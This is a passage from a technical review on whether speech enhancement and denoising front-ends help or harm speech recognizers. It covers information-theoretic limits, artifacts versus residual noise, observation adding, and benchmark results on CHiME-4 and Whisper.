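The first row uses UrbanSound8K, and the other rows average results over three sound collections. The external detector did well in this comparison, removing nearly as many hallucinations as the gated projection and also lowering WER. The projection needs no second model, but it loses some speech. With the gate, large-v3 discarded 2.86% of the clean LibriSpeech clips as non-speech, and the medium model discarded 9.97% of the harder ones. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala suggest flagging doubtful clips for review instead of deleting them, which would reduce this loss if someone has time to review them.

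Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, adjust the hidden representations in Whisper's encoder. They report that the hallucination rate of large-v3 fell from 86.88% to 27.33%, with a small loss of accuracy on speech.

All these side effects were measured on fairly clean read speech, where a recognizer has little reason to mistake a voice for noise. Zolkepli's results suggest that they may be larger elsewhere. He tested a Malay version of Whisper whose training had included non-speech audio, and found that it had learned to write less whether or not anyone was talking. It wrote words for only 16.7% of silent clips, but it also recovered only 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for the original model, and it returned nothing for 58.0% of clips with repeated speech.

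As a remedy, he collected the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, had a speech synthesizer speak them, and trained the model on these recordings along with the non-speech audio. Adding the spoken examples improved the recovery of real phrases in 32 of 33 paired comparisons and also reduced invented words in 31. The best version recovered 82.7% of the phrases and wrote words for 2.4% of silent clips. It still wrote words for 47.8% of real recordings without voices, which were chosen because they had made a model fail.

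## Whether cleaning a signal can help a classifier in theory

An enhancement front-end changes a classifier's input but not the classifier itself. This can make a real classifier more or less accurate, although a well-known argument from information theory shows that it cannot help an ideal one.

### The data processing inequality

Suppose a classifier has to decide whether a heart sound is normal or abnormal. In this section y is the label, x is the noisy recording and z is whatever a denoiser computes from x. The mutual information between recording and label,

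$$I(x,y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

measures how much the recording reveals about the label, and it is zero if the two are independent. The data processing inequality is

$$I(x,y) \ge I(z,y)$$

It holds whenever z depends on y only through x. A denoiser meets this condition even if its developers trained it on thousands of other recordings, because x is the only information it receives about this patient.

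A similar result holds for error rates. The optimal Bayes classifier knows the true probabilities and picks the likelier label for every input. With two classes, its error is

$$\epsilon_x = \sum_x \min\{p(x,\,y{=}1),\ p(x,\,y{=}2)\}$$

No denoiser can lower the error of the best possible classifier for x. If a classifier had a lower error on the denoised signal z, then applying the denoiser to x followed by that classifier would be a classifier for x that beats the best possible one, which is a contradiction.

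Cleaning can, however, raise the error. Suppose there are only two possible recordings, A and B. Of all patients, 50% are normal and produce A, 10% are abnormal and produce A, 10% are normal and produce B, and 30% are abnormal and produce B. The Bayes classifier labels A normal and B abnormal, and is wrong for 20% of patients. If a denoiser turns both recordings into the same output, the best choice is to label everyone normal, which is wrong for 40%.

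If "normal" had also been the likelier label for B, merging the two would not have increased the error. Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019), in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*, prove the general condition that processing leaves the Bayes error unchanged exactly when it never gives the same output for signals whose likelier labels differ. A denoiser can remove fan hum without increasing this error, provided that it never makes a heart with a murmur sound like one without. They conclude that if we know how a signal was degraded, restoring it is useless for classification, and that we should instead train the classifier on simulated degraded signals.

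This advice assumes that the classifier can learn the true probabilities and has unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) examines the case where computing power is limited. An encrypted message contains as much information as the original, but a reader who cannot break the code cannot use that information until someone decrypts the message. The paper describes this as "invalidating" the data processing inequality, but the inequality is a theorem about mutual information and remains true. *Data Checklist* (2024) more carefully says that processing creates no new information but can make existing information more usable for a given family of models.

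### A gain for every finite training set

Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, study a classifier that has to learn from a limited number of examples. Each example is a list of d numbers. Examples of one class scatter around the mean −μ and examples of the other around μ, with the same Gaussian noise of variance σ² in every direction. The separation of the classes is

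$$S = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}$$

so S = 4 puts the two means four standard deviations apart. The Bayes classifier picks the nearer mean. Its error is Q(√S), where Q(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds a.

A real classifier has to estimate the class means from training data. The one in the paper averages N training examples of each class and assigns each input to the class with the nearer average. It approaches the Bayes classifier as N grows, so a poor choice of classifier can't explain any benefit from processing.

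The processing is a projection, z = Ax, that reduces d numbers to k and satisfies

$$AA^{\top} = I_k, \qquad \lVert A\mu\rVert = \lVert\mu\rVert$$

The condition on AAᵀ ensures that the projection never magnifies the noise, and the condition on μ ensures that the class means stay as far apart as before. The projection therefore keeps all the class information by assumption and discards only directions that contain only noise.

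It helps because the classifier has fewer numbers to estimate. On average, the squared distance between an estimated mean and the true one is σ²d/N before the projection and σ²k/N after it. With balanced training data, the error is approximately

$$\hat p = Q\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{S}}{\sqrt{1+\left(\frac{d}{2S}+1\right)\frac{1}{N}+\frac{d}{4S}\,\frac{1}{N^2}}}\right)$$

and the projection simply replaces d with k. Since d appears only in the denominator, a smaller dimension gives a lower approximate error for every finite N. This does not contradict the data processing inequality, because both errors approach the same floor, Q(√S), as N grows.

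The table below applies this formula to an example with S = 4 and a reduction from 1,000 dimensions to 100. The example does not come from the paper.

| Training examples per class | Error before projection (%) | Error after projection (%) | Relative reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.2 | 33.0 | 25 |
| 50 | 14.4 | 3.8 | 74 |
| 500 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 34 |
| 5,000 | 2.41 | 2.29 | 5 |
| Unlimited | 2.28 | 2.28 | 0 |

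With 50 examples and σ = 1, the squared distance between each estimated mean and the true mean averages 20, which is more than the squared distance of 16 between the classes. The projection reduces this error to 2. With 5,000 examples, the error is only 0.2 even without the projection, so the projection can help little.

The theorem compares approximate error rates. The paper bounds the approximation error only to the order of 1/√d before the projection and 1/√k after it. For k = 100, the error could easily exceed the difference of 0.12 percentage points in the row for 5,000 examples. Turgeman and Tirer also ran simulations that reduced 2,000 dimensions to 1,000, repeating each setting 100 times. The measured gains closely matched the formula, which makes the result more convincing.

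A more serious objection is that the projection relies on data the plain classifier never gets. It requires the direction of μ, which Turgeman and Tirer show how to learn from unlabelled examples. Their simulations used 50,000 of these, and increasing the number to five million brought the gain closer to the theoretical one. In the extreme case of k = 1, the projection places every example on the line that joins the two classes, so the classifier needs labelled examples only to determine which end belongs to which class and where to divide them. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the unlabelled data, and a classifier that could learn from them directly might not need a separate stage.

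### Class balance and separation

Turgeman and Tirer also consider training sets with N examples of one class and γN of the other (γ < 1), while both classes remain equally common in the test data. They prove a gain here too, but only for S up to 1 and, if γ is below about 0.16, only when N is above a minimum. In the simulations, the gain was larger when the training set was less balanced.

They derive that, for large training sets, the relative gain shrinks in proportion to (d − k)/N_T, where N_T is the total number of examples. The constant in their published approximation appears to be wrong. For the row with 5,000 examples per class, the approximation gives a gain of 8.0%, but the full formula gives 5.1%. The derivation has a term 3 + γ where the preceding line implies 3 − γ, and correcting the sign gives 5.3%. The correction does not change the conclusion that imbalance raises the gain.

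With many training examples, well-separated classes gain less from the projection. But the largest relative gain over all training-set sizes increases with the separation S. Many errors are unavoidable when the classes overlap heavily, whereas when they are far apart, nearly all the errors of a poorly trained classifier come from its bad estimates of the means, which the projection improves.

### Denoising images before classification

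To test whether real networks behave similarly, Turgeman and Tirer added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. They trained one classifier (ResNet18, a standard image network) on the noisy pictures and another on denoised versions, then tested each on the same kind of pictures it was trained on. The denoiser was a separate network trained on 15,000 other pictures. The table gives average error rates over six runs for two noise levels σ, with relative reductions calculated from the published rates.

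| Training images | Noisy, σ = 0.25 (%) | Denoised (%) | Relative reduction (%) | Noisy, σ = 0.4 (%) | Denoised (%) | Relative reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 71.1 | 63.3 | 11.0 | 74.5 | 64.8 | 12.9 |
| 3,000 | 63.2 | 54.6 | 13.6 | 67.9 | 58.3 | 14.1 |
| 5,000 | 60.4 | 49.8 | 17.6 | 65.0 | 56.2 | 13.5 |
| 10,000 | 46.2 | 42.4 | 8.1 | 54.7 | 49.6 | 9.3 |
| 35,000 | 35.8 | 33.8 | 5.4 | 45.4 | 43.2 | 4.8 |

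Denoising lowered the error at every size, and the relative gain rose and then fell, as in the theory. The gain at 35,000 images was small compared with the error that the noise added, since the same network had an error of about 10% on clean images.

The evidence on noise level is weaker. The theory predicts a higher peak for the cleaner images, and they did peak higher, at 17.6% compared with 14.1% for the noisier images. But the higher peak depends on a single training-set size, 5,000, where the standard deviation of the error rates between runs was 1.4 to 1.8 points. At five of the eight sizes in the full results, the noisier images gained more. Turgeman and Tirer also repeated the test with half of the classes under-represented, but published those results only as plots, so the simulations are the clearer evidence on class balance.

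Extra data may explain some of the gain here as well. With 1,000 labelled pictures, the system with the denoiser had learned from sixteen times as many pictures as the system without it. Results were similar when the denoiser learned from noisy pictures alone, so it did not need clean examples. But the system with the denoiser still learned from more pictures than the one without it.

Another experiment used an encoder that reduced each noisy picture to 256 numbers instead of producing a cleaned picture. The encoder was trained without labels on noisy pictures from 100 classes. At the lower noise level, the classification error fell from 80.0% to 48.7% with 5,000 labelled pictures, and from 40.1% to 36.6% with 50,000. The classifier that used the 256 numbers was a different kind of network from the one that used the pictures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the encoding. Still,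 it suggests that a compact input helps a classifier more than one that looks clean.

If the same pattern holds for sound, a heart-sound classifier with a few hundred labelled recordings has more to gain from a front-end than a recognizer trained on a very large collection of speech. This is an extrapolation, because the theorem covers two-way labels, not sequences of words.

### Retrained and frozen classifiers

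All these results are for classifiers retrained on the processed data. In practice, people often put a front-end before a frozen model, whose parameters stay the same. Neither the theorem nor the image experiments cover that case.

Suppose each input is a single number, the class means are −2 and 2, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier divides the classes at 0. Its error is 2.3%. If a front-end subtracts 3 from every input, no information is lost, since one could add the 3 back. Retraining the classifier on the output moves its boundary to −3 and keeps its error at 2.3%. A frozen classifier still divides the classes at 0, so it mislabels most of the upper class and has an error of 42%. But if a faulty sensor had already added 3 to every input, the same subtraction would undo the shift and lower the frozen classifier's error from 42% to 2.3%.

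*Back to the Source* (2022) describes a method for making inputs more like a frozen image classifier's training data. It uses a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise in steps, trained on the same kind of pictures as the classifier. The model adds noise to each unfamiliar test picture and then removes it, using the original as a guide. The system combines the classifier's predictions for the original and processed pictures according to their confidence, which offers some protection when the processing goes wrong.

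Processing that narrows the gap between test and training data improves a frozen classifier only if it also keeps the class information. Turgeman and Tirer call the improvement trivial, but a narrower gap alone does not guarantee it. For example, a generator that ignored its input and returned a random clean heartbeat, normal or abnormal in the same proportions as the training data, would match the training distribution perfectly, but the classifier's output would not depend on the patient's heartbeat.

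Liu and colleagues analysed the choice of restoration method for a frozen classifier. They define the lowest error it can reach as

$$C(D,P) = \min_{\text{restorer}} \ \varepsilon(\hat{x}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\Delta(s,\hat{x})] \le D, \quad d(p_s, p_{\hat{x}}) \le P$$

Here s is the original signal, x̂ the restored one and ε the classifier's error. D limits the average distortion, and P limits how far restored signals as a group may differ from natural ones. They prove that loosening either limit never raises the minimum ε and may lower it, so the restorer with the least distortion or the most natural output is not necessarily best for the classifier. When the damage is unknown, they recommend choosing the restorer by the classifier's error.

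Speech enhancement can also add artifacts that make the input less like a frozen recognizer's training data. *How does end-to-end speech recognition training impact speech enhancement artifacts?* (2023) notes that recognizers trained on varied noise tend to gain only slightly from a single-microphone enhancer, or even get worse. Retraining the recognizer helps. In *Rethinking Processing Distortions* (2024), two enhancers gave better results with a recognizer whose training included enhanced speech than with one trained only on noisy speech. When the training included both noisy and enhanced speech, mixing some of the unprocessed recording back into the enhanced signal reduced errors further, which suggests that the recognizer had not fully adapted to the artifacts.

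## Noise suppression by masking and the errors it adds

A masking enhancer turns down the parts of a recording where noise dominates. It is a common form of predictive enhancer, which outputs a single estimate of the clean signal. As before, y is the noisy recording, s is the speech as it arrives at the microphone, n is the noise, and ŝ is the enhancer's output.

### Transform, estimate, multiply, invert

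The enhancer first computes the short-time Fourier transform of the recording. The cell for frequency f and frame t holds a complex number Y(f,t), whose angle is the phase. A neural network then estimates a gain M(f,t) for every cell, and the enhancer multiplies the two:

$$\hat S(f,t) = M(f,t)\,Y(f,t)$$

An inverse transform turns each frame back into a short stretch of waveform, and adding up the overlapping stretches gives ŝ. The network in *Effect of Noise Suppression Losses on Speech Distortion and ASR Performance* (Braun and Gamper, 2022) estimates a gain for each of 161 frequencies every 10 milliseconds, or about 16,000 gains per second.

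Anyone who has the speech and the noise separately can compute what the gains should be. One standard answer is the ideal ratio mask, which Araki, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Residual Noise and Artifacts in Speech Enhancement Errors*, write as

$$M(f,t) = \left(\frac{|S(f,t)|^2}{|S(f,t)|^2+|N(f,t)|^2}\right)^{1/2}$$

The faint consonant from the first section has a speech energy of 0.001 under a hum of 0.01, so its ideal gain is 0.30. The loud vowel, with an energy of 1, gets 0.995. The gain of 0.30 lowers the energy in the consonant's cell from 0.011 to 0.001, which is the energy of the clean speech. But the cell still contains ten times as much hum as speech, because the gain reduces both by the same factor.

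Newer systems can do more than scale the cells. Braun and Gamper's network outputs complex gains, which also shift the phase. *Parallel Time-Band Mixing with Learned Observation-Adding for Robust ASR Front-Ends* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a second estimate R to the product, giving Ŝ = MY + R, so the enhancer can add energy to cells where the recording has too little. Conv-TasNet, the basis of several enhancers discussed below, replaces the Fourier transform with one learned from data.

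### What the training loss rewards

In use, the network must estimate the gains from the noisy recording alone. It learns to do this from pairs of noisy and clean speech, with a loss that measures how far its output is from the clean original. If the loss is the plain squared difference in each cell, deleting the faint consonant adds 0.001 to it, as much as a 3% error in the vowel's magnitude, so training on this loss does little to preserve faint sounds.

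Braun and Gamper therefore compress the magnitudes first:

$$L = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(\lambda\sum\left|S^{c}-\hat S^{c}\right|^2 + (1-\lambda)\sum\Big||S|^{c}-|\hat S|^{c}\Big|^2\right)$$

Here the power c = 0.3 applies only to the magnitude of each cell, not its phase, and σ adjusts for the loudness of the speech. The first sum compares magnitude and phase, and the second compares only magnitude. Deleting the consonant now adds about an eighth as much to the loss as deleting the vowel, instead of a thousandth.

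Even this loss penalizes leftover hum in a pause as much as a missing consonant of the same energy. A recognizer trained on noisy speech may cope with the hum, but it has to guess the missing consonant.

Uncertainty makes such deletions more likely. Where noise covers a cell completely, the output with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all plausible values. If the phase is unknown, these values are complex numbers that point in every direction, so their average is close to zero. This would explain why Braun and Gamper got stronger noise suppression but more distorted speech when they varied λ to put more weight on the first sum. They settled on λ = 0.3 as a compromise.

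Removing faint speech along with the noise is usually called over-suppression. *Where Speech Enhancement Hurts Recognition* (Huo, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes it as the loss of low-energy cues that a recognizer still relies on. If the network gives the consonant a gain of 0.1 instead of 0.30, the log-Mel feature falls 9.6 dB below its clean value. Without enhancement, it would have been 10.4 dB above. The two errors are nearly the same size, but a recognizer trained on noisy speech has probably seen far more features raised by noise than lowered by over-suppression.

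Braun and Gamper tested their suppressor with Microsoft's commercial recognition service. On noisy recordings from a public challenge, the predicted rating for background noise improved from 3.05 to 4.28 out of 5, while the rating for the speech itself fell slightly, from 3.87 to 3.79. Word error rate (WER) rose from 27.9% to 30.1% on these recordings, from 16.5% to 18.4% on real meetings, and from 5.7% to 5.9% on high-quality recordings. They then tried weighting the training loss by the output of networks that predict WER and listeners' ratings, and adding loss terms from networks that recognize speech or other sounds. None of these versions brought WER below that of the unprocessed audio on any of the three test sets.

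### Dividing the error into residual noise and artifacts

To find out what is wrong with an enhanced signal, researchers use a decomposition that Vincent and colleagues published in 2006 for measuring how well software separates sound sources. It treats a waveform of T samples as a vector with T dimensions. Every mixture of the speech and the noise, at whatever volumes, lies in the plane that the vectors s and n span. Let P_s be the projection onto the line through s, and P_{s,n} the projection onto the plane. The output then splits into three parts:

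$$s_{\text{target}} = P_s\hat s,\qquad e_{\text{noise}} = P_{s,n}\hat s - P_s\hat s,\qquad e_{\text{artif}} = \hat s - P_{s,n}\hat s$$

The target part is the original speech at some volume. The residual noise e_noise lies in the plane, so speech with this error could occur in an ordinary noisy recording. The artifact e_artif is at right angles to the plane, so no mixture of the original speech and noise contains it. Three ratios compare the sizes of these parts:

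$$\mathrm{SDR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\lVert s_{\text{target}}\rVert^2}{\lVert e_{\text{noise}}+e_{\text{artif}}\rVert^2}$$

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\lVert s_{\text{target}}\rVert^2}{\lVert e_{\text{noise}}\rVert^2},\qquad \mathrm{SAR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\lVert s_{\text{target}}+e_{\text{noise}}\rVert^2}{\lVert e_{\text{artif}}\rVert^2}$$

Signal-to-distortion ratio (SDR) counts all the error, signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) counts only the residual noise, and signal-to-artifact ratio (SAR) counts only the artifacts. Higher values are better for all three.

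For example, a three-sample recording of speech (2, 0, 0) and noise (0, 1, 0) is their sum, (2, 1, 0). If the enhancer outputs (1.8, 0.2, 0.6), the target part is (1.8, 0, 0), the residual noise is (0, 0.2, 0), and the artifact, which was in neither the speech nor the noise, is (0, 0, 0.6). The enhancer has removed most of the noise, so the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) rises from 6.0 dB in the recording to 10 log₁₀(3.24/0.04), or 19.1 dB. The signal-to-artifact ratio (SAR) is 10 log₁₀(3.28/0.36), or 9.6 dB.

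In practice, measurements also allow for short delays. The projection is P = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ, where the columns of A are copies of the speech, or of the speech and the noise, each delayed by a different number of samples. *Rethinking Processing Distortions* uses 512 copies of each signal, covering 32 milliseconds at 16,000 samples per second. A fixed filter of that length, such as one that cuts the bass, therefore creates no artifacts. A mask changes from frame to frame, so it generally creates artifacts even when every gain is ideal. When Araki and colleagues applied the ideal ratio mask to speech in babble noise, the artifacts were larger than the residual noise.

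### Scaling the two errors separately

The idea that artifacts harm recognition more than residual noise does comes from *How bad are artifacts?* (Iwamoto, Ochiai and colleagues, 2022) and its follow-up by largely the same researchers, *Rethinking Processing Distortions* (2024). The researchers reasoned that training on noisy speech exposes a recognizer to residual noise many times, but artifacts are too varied for any training set to cover.

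To test this, they simulated speech in noise at an SNR of 0 dB, ran an enhancer of the Conv-TasNet type, and split its output into the three parts. They then put the parts back together in different proportions:

$$\hat s_{\omega} = s_{\text{target}} + \omega_{\text{noise}}\,e_{\text{noise}} + \omega_{\text{artif}}\,e_{\text{artif}}$$

The weights on the artifacts and the residual noise each ranged from almost zero to 1.5. With both weights at 1, which gives the enhancer's original output, WER was no better than for the unprocessed recording. Reducing the artifacts lowered WER greatly, while reducing the residual noise made much less difference. The 2024 follow-up found the same pattern with a second person talking in the background.

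Changing one error while keeping everything else the same gives stronger evidence than a correlation. But the method needs the speech and the noise separately, so it works only on simulated recordings, and the recognizer was an older type that combines a neural network with a hidden Markov model.

The follow-up also trained enhancers with a loss that gives artifacts extra weight:

$$L = -10\log_{10}\frac{\lVert s_{\text{target}}\rVert^2}{\lVert e_{\text{noise}}+\alpha\,e_{\text{artif}}\rVert^2},\qquad \alpha>1$$

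With a second talker, the denominator also includes that person's voice. On the simulated recordings with one talker, WER was 15.9% without enhancement, 16.6% with an enhancer trained to maximize SNR, and 13.0% with the new loss at α = 1.5.

### Observation adding

A simpler remedy leaves both models alone and mixes some of the recording back into the enhanced signal:

$$\bar s = (1-\omega)\,\hat s + \omega\,y$$

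Engineers had long used this step, observation adding, to hide the unpleasant chirping tones that older noise suppressors leave behind. In the three-sample example, a mix of equal parts (ω = 0.5) gives:

| Signal | Samples | SDR (dB) | SNR (dB) | SAR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | (2, 1, 0) | 6.0 | 6.0 | no artifacts |
| Enhanced | (1.8, 0.2, 0.6) | 9.1 | 19.1 | 9.6 |
| Equal mix | (1.9, 0.6, 0.3) | 9.0 | 10.0 | 16.4 |

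The total error, as measured by SDR, hardly changes, but much of the artifact is gone and more noise has taken its place. The recording is the sum of speech and noise, so it contains no artifacts, and mixing it in halves those of the enhancer. Iwamoto and colleagues proved that this holds generally. For the mixing formula above, as restated in the follow-up, the gain in SAR is

$$10\log_{10}\left[1+\frac{\omega^2\lVert y\rVert^2 + 2\omega(1-\omega)\langle\hat s,y\rangle}{(1-\omega)^2\lVert P_{s,n}\hat s\rVert^2}\right]$$

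which is positive whenever the inner product ⟨ŝ, y⟩ is positive, meaning that the output points roughly the same way as the recording. This condition is so mild that a random vector would meet it half the time. The proof does assume that the recording is exactly speech plus noise. A clipped recording already contains distortion that is neither, and observation adding would bring it back.

A higher SAR is not useful in itself, since the unprocessed recording has no artifacts at all. When the follow-up study added SAR directly to the training loss, the enhancer returned its noisy input nearly unchanged for some utterances, which raised the average SAR without improving WER.

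Observation adding did help in moderation, however. On the real recordings of CHiME-3, a widely used set of sentences read aloud in public places, WER was 28.7% without enhancement, 31.7% with enhancement alone, and 22.5% with observation adding at ω = 0.4. The new training loss alone lowered WER to 22.3%, and observation adding did not improve it further, presumably because both methods make the same trade-off. Observation adding helped most with an enhancer built on the ordinary Fourier transform. That enhancer raised WER on simulated speech from 15.9% to 26.3%, and observation adding lowered it to 14.6%.

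The enhancer with the new loss and the SNR-trained enhancer with observation adding both had a SAR of 16.7 dB and a WER of 13.0%, although their SNRs were 13.1 and 6.8 dB, respectively. These equal error rates support the main idea particularly well because the second enhancer's output contained over four times as much residual noise relative to the speech.

### The CHiME-4 comparison

*Rethinking Processing Distortions* and its predecessor left open whether a stronger recognizer would tolerate artifacts. *How does end-to-end speech recognition training impact speech enhancement artifacts?* examined this in 2023 with CHiME-4, which contains recordings from buses, cafés, pedestrian areas and street junctions. The enhancer was again Conv-TasNet, and the recognizer was a Transformer that took its input from WavLM, a large model trained on a great deal of unlabelled speech and noise.

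After training the enhancer and the recognizer separately, the researchers also retrained one or both. When they retrained the enhancer, they included the recognizer's loss, so the enhancer learned to produce signals that led to correct words. WavLM stayed frozen throughout. In the table below, SNR and SAR describe the simulated recordings before observation adding.

| Configuration | SNR (dB) | SAR (dB) | WER, simulated (%) | WER, real (%) | Simulated, with observation adding (%) | Real, with observation adding (%) |
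|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enhancement | 4.7 | no artifacts | 8.4 | 4.8 | – | – |
| Separately trained enhancer | 21.5 | 9.4 | 12.3 | 9.4 | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| Recognizer retrained | 21.5 | 9.4 | 11.4 | 8.8 | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| Enhancer retrained | 16.3 | 10.8 | 6.2 | 3.9 | 5.9 | 3.8 |
| Both retrained | 15.7 | 10.7 | 6.1 | 3.8 | 5.9 | 3.8 |

Even with WavLM, the separately trained enhancer raised the error rate on real recordings from 4.8% for unprocessed audio to 9.4%. Observation adding lowered it to 4.3%, and joint training of both models lowered it to 3.8%. The difference between observation adding and retraining the enhancer was statistically significant on real recordings but not on simulated ones.

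Joint training reached its result by removing less noise. The SNR of the enhanced signal fell from 21.5 to 15.7 dB, so it contained almost four times as much residual noise relative to the speech, while the SAR rose from 9.4 to 10.7 dB, indicating fewer artifacts. This tradeoff resulted from training the enhancer on the recognizer's errors and was not explicitly programmed. Observation adding makes the same tradeoff by hand.

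Joint training raised SAR by only 1.3 dB, which means that the artifacts lost about a quarter of their energy, yet WER on the same simulated recordings halved. Observation adding raised SAR much further, to 13.3 dB, but left slightly more errors than joint training did (6.4% compared with 6.1%). Joint training probably also changed which artifacts remained, a difference that SAR does not measure because it is a single ratio.

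Retraining only the recognizer helped little, unlike in the follow-up. This may be because WavLM was frozen, so only the layers above it could adapt. With log-Mel features instead of WavLM, the same retraining lowered WER on real recordings from 27.1% to 19.2%. This was still worse than the 16.4% for unprocessed audio and the 15.8% for observation adding with the original recognizer.

### Choosing how much to mix in

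The CHiME-4 study chose each weight by trying eleven values on a development set with known transcripts. For the separately trained enhancer on real recordings, the best weight was 0.6, which means more than half of the signal was unprocessed. Many users have no transcripts for choosing a weight this way, and the best weight may differ between recordings.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Intelligibility-Guided Observation Addition for Noisy ASR*, take the weight from the recognizer itself. They run it on both versions and use its confidence in each:

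$$\omega = \frac{\mathrm{conf}(y)}{\mathrm{conf}(y)+\mathrm{conf}(\hat s)}$$

Shen and colleagues instead train a small network to predict the weight from three statistics that compare the recording with the enhanced signal, such as the ratio of their energies. Its training targets are the weights that bring the mix closest to the clean speech, so it needs no recognizer. Both groups tested a large Whisper model on real CHiME-4 recordings:

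| Enhancer | Unprocessed, WER (%) | Enhanced (%) | Mixed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP-SENet (Li and colleagues) | 6.48 | 15.75 | 5.86 |
| Demucs (Li and colleagues) | 6.48 | 29.65 | 6.60 |
| Time-band mixer (Shen and colleagues) | 6.69 | 6.60 | 6.24 |

The enhancers differ far more than the mixtures do. Li and colleagues trained theirs on a different collection, VoiceBank-DEMAND, so CHiME-4 was a distribution shift for it. Shen and colleagues trained theirs on CHiME-4's own speech with added noise and selected the final version using CHiME-4's real development recordings. Their enhancer did not worsen recognition even without mixing, and a fixed weight of 0.2 lowered WER to 6.42%. The predicted weight lowered WER only slightly further, and they report no significance test.

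With Demucs, the mix was slightly worse than the original audio. Observation adding therefore limits the damage from a poor enhancer but does not guarantee a gain. The mix can still be better than both the original and the enhanced audio. With MP-SENet, Whisper's error rate was 5.86% on the mix, compared with 7.55% when Li and colleagues had the system pick whichever version had the higher confidence.

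Over-suppression affects some sounds and not others, which is a reason to adjust the weight more finely. But when Li and colleagues gave every frame its own weight, WER for a wav2vec2 recognizer rose from 24.0% to 25.3% on the same recordings. They suspect that abrupt changes in weight between neighbouring frames disturb the recognizer. *Mitigating Over-Suppression in Speech Enhancement via Inference-Time Rethink-and-Refine Correction Module* (2026) describes a method with one weight for each word or phoneme and extra processing at the boundaries. The weights are chosen for perceptual quality and robustness, so they may not be the ones that give the fewest recognition errors.

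### Artifacts and human listeners

Artifacts also make speech harder for people to understand. Araki and colleagues asked listeners in Japan to write down four-syllable words spoken in babble noise, at SNRs from −9 to +3 dB. They chose unfamiliar words, which are hard to guess from context or habit. They cleaned the recordings with the ideal ratio mask and then scaled the artifacts and the residual noise separately, as Iwamoto and colleagues had done. One group of 31 people heard versions with different amounts of artifact, and another 31 heard versions with different amounts of residual noise.

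Changing the artifacts strongly affected the share of words that people wrote correctly, while changing the residual noise had little effect. A recognizer tested on the same words showed the same pattern. The comparison somewhat favours this result because the artifacts were larger than the residual noise to begin with, so scaling them changed the signal more. Araki and colleagues leave a test with errors of equal size to future work.

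Observation adding did badly in this experiment. An equal mix of the enhanced speech and the unprocessed recording was easier to understand than the recording alone but much harder than the enhanced speech, and the recognizer made more errors on the mix than on the enhanced speech. Araki and colleagues suggest that the weight on the recording was too high and that babble is a harder noise than the public-place noise in CHiME-3. The ideal mask may be another reason. It uses the true speech and noise, which no real enhancer has, so its output was much better than the recording, and mixing the recording back in added noise with little benefit.

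### Where in the enhancer the harm arises

The decomposition locates the harm in the output and does not show which operation caused it. Huo and colleagues make this objection, and observation adding illustrates it. Applied to a masking enhancer, the mix is the same as using a different mask:

$$\bar S = \big[(1-\omega)M + \omega\big]\,Y$$

With ω = 0.5, observation adding raises the gain of an over-suppressed consonant from 0.1 to 0.55. If the original gains lie between 0 and 1, the new ones cannot fall below 0.5. Observation adding therefore restores deleted speech and also dilutes any sounds that the enhancer has introduced, so we cannot tell from a lower WER which of the two effects helped.

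SAR does not separate them either, because it counts both as artifacts. It also measures their energy and ignores their importance for the words. Suppose an utterance consists of a vowel with amplitude 10 and a consonant with amplitude 1, and the enhancer deletes only the consonant. The output still has a SAR of 20 dB, higher than that of any enhanced signal in the CHiME-4 comparison.

Huo and colleagues look inside the enhancer instead. They write each complex gain as a magnitude and a phase shift, M = Ae^{jφ}, and vary the strength of each separately:

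$$M_{\alpha,\gamma} = A^{\alpha}e^{j\gamma\phi}$$

The parameters α and γ set the strength of the mask. When both are 0, the recording is unchanged, and when both are 1, the full mask applies. In tests with two enhancers and three recognizers, the error rate depended mainly on the magnitude part of the mask, and the best strength differed between recognizers. Applying the estimated phase shift gave no consistent benefit.

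## Tests of noise suppression before modern speech recognizers

Most people who use a noise suppressor can only switch it on or off, so they need to know whether the recognizer makes fewer errors on the enhanced recording than on the original.

### Forty comparisons on mock consultations

Chondhekar and colleagues tested noise suppression with MetricGAN+, a predictive enhancer from 2021. It applies a mask to the magnitudes, keeps the phase of the noisy recording, and is trained to score well on perceptual measures such as PESQ. They took EkaCare's 500 mock consultations and added hospital background noise at 10, 30 and 50 dB, short sounds such as beeps and slamming doors at the same levels, and white noise at three amplitudes. Counting the original recordings, this gave ten conditions for each of four recognizers.

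Enhancement raised semantic WER in all 40 comparisons, by 1.1 to 46.6 percentage points, with a median of 3.3. The table shows the error rates before and after enhancement for the loudest version of each noise.

| Recognizer | Background noise, 10 dB (%) | Short noises, 10 dB (%) | White noise, highest amplitude (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 8.82 → 25.83 | 8.0 → 17.68 | 16.19 → 51.11 |
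| Parakeet | 10.86 → 16.79 | 10.05 → 13.29 | 15.58 → 27.48 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 7.34 → 12.32 | 6.42 → 9.52 | 11.2 → 57.77 |
| Parrotlet-a | 4.22 → 9.24 | 3.49 → 6.88 | 7.69 → 22.46 |

Whisper's error rate rose from 6.54% with faint background noise at 50 dB to 8.82% with louder noise at 10 dB, so even a perfect denoiser could have prevented only about two errors per hundred words, whereas MetricGAN+ added 17 errors per hundred words. White noise caused more errors that a denoiser could have prevented, but MetricGAN+ added the most errors with this noise. It also raised the error rate by 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points on the original recordings, which had no added noise.

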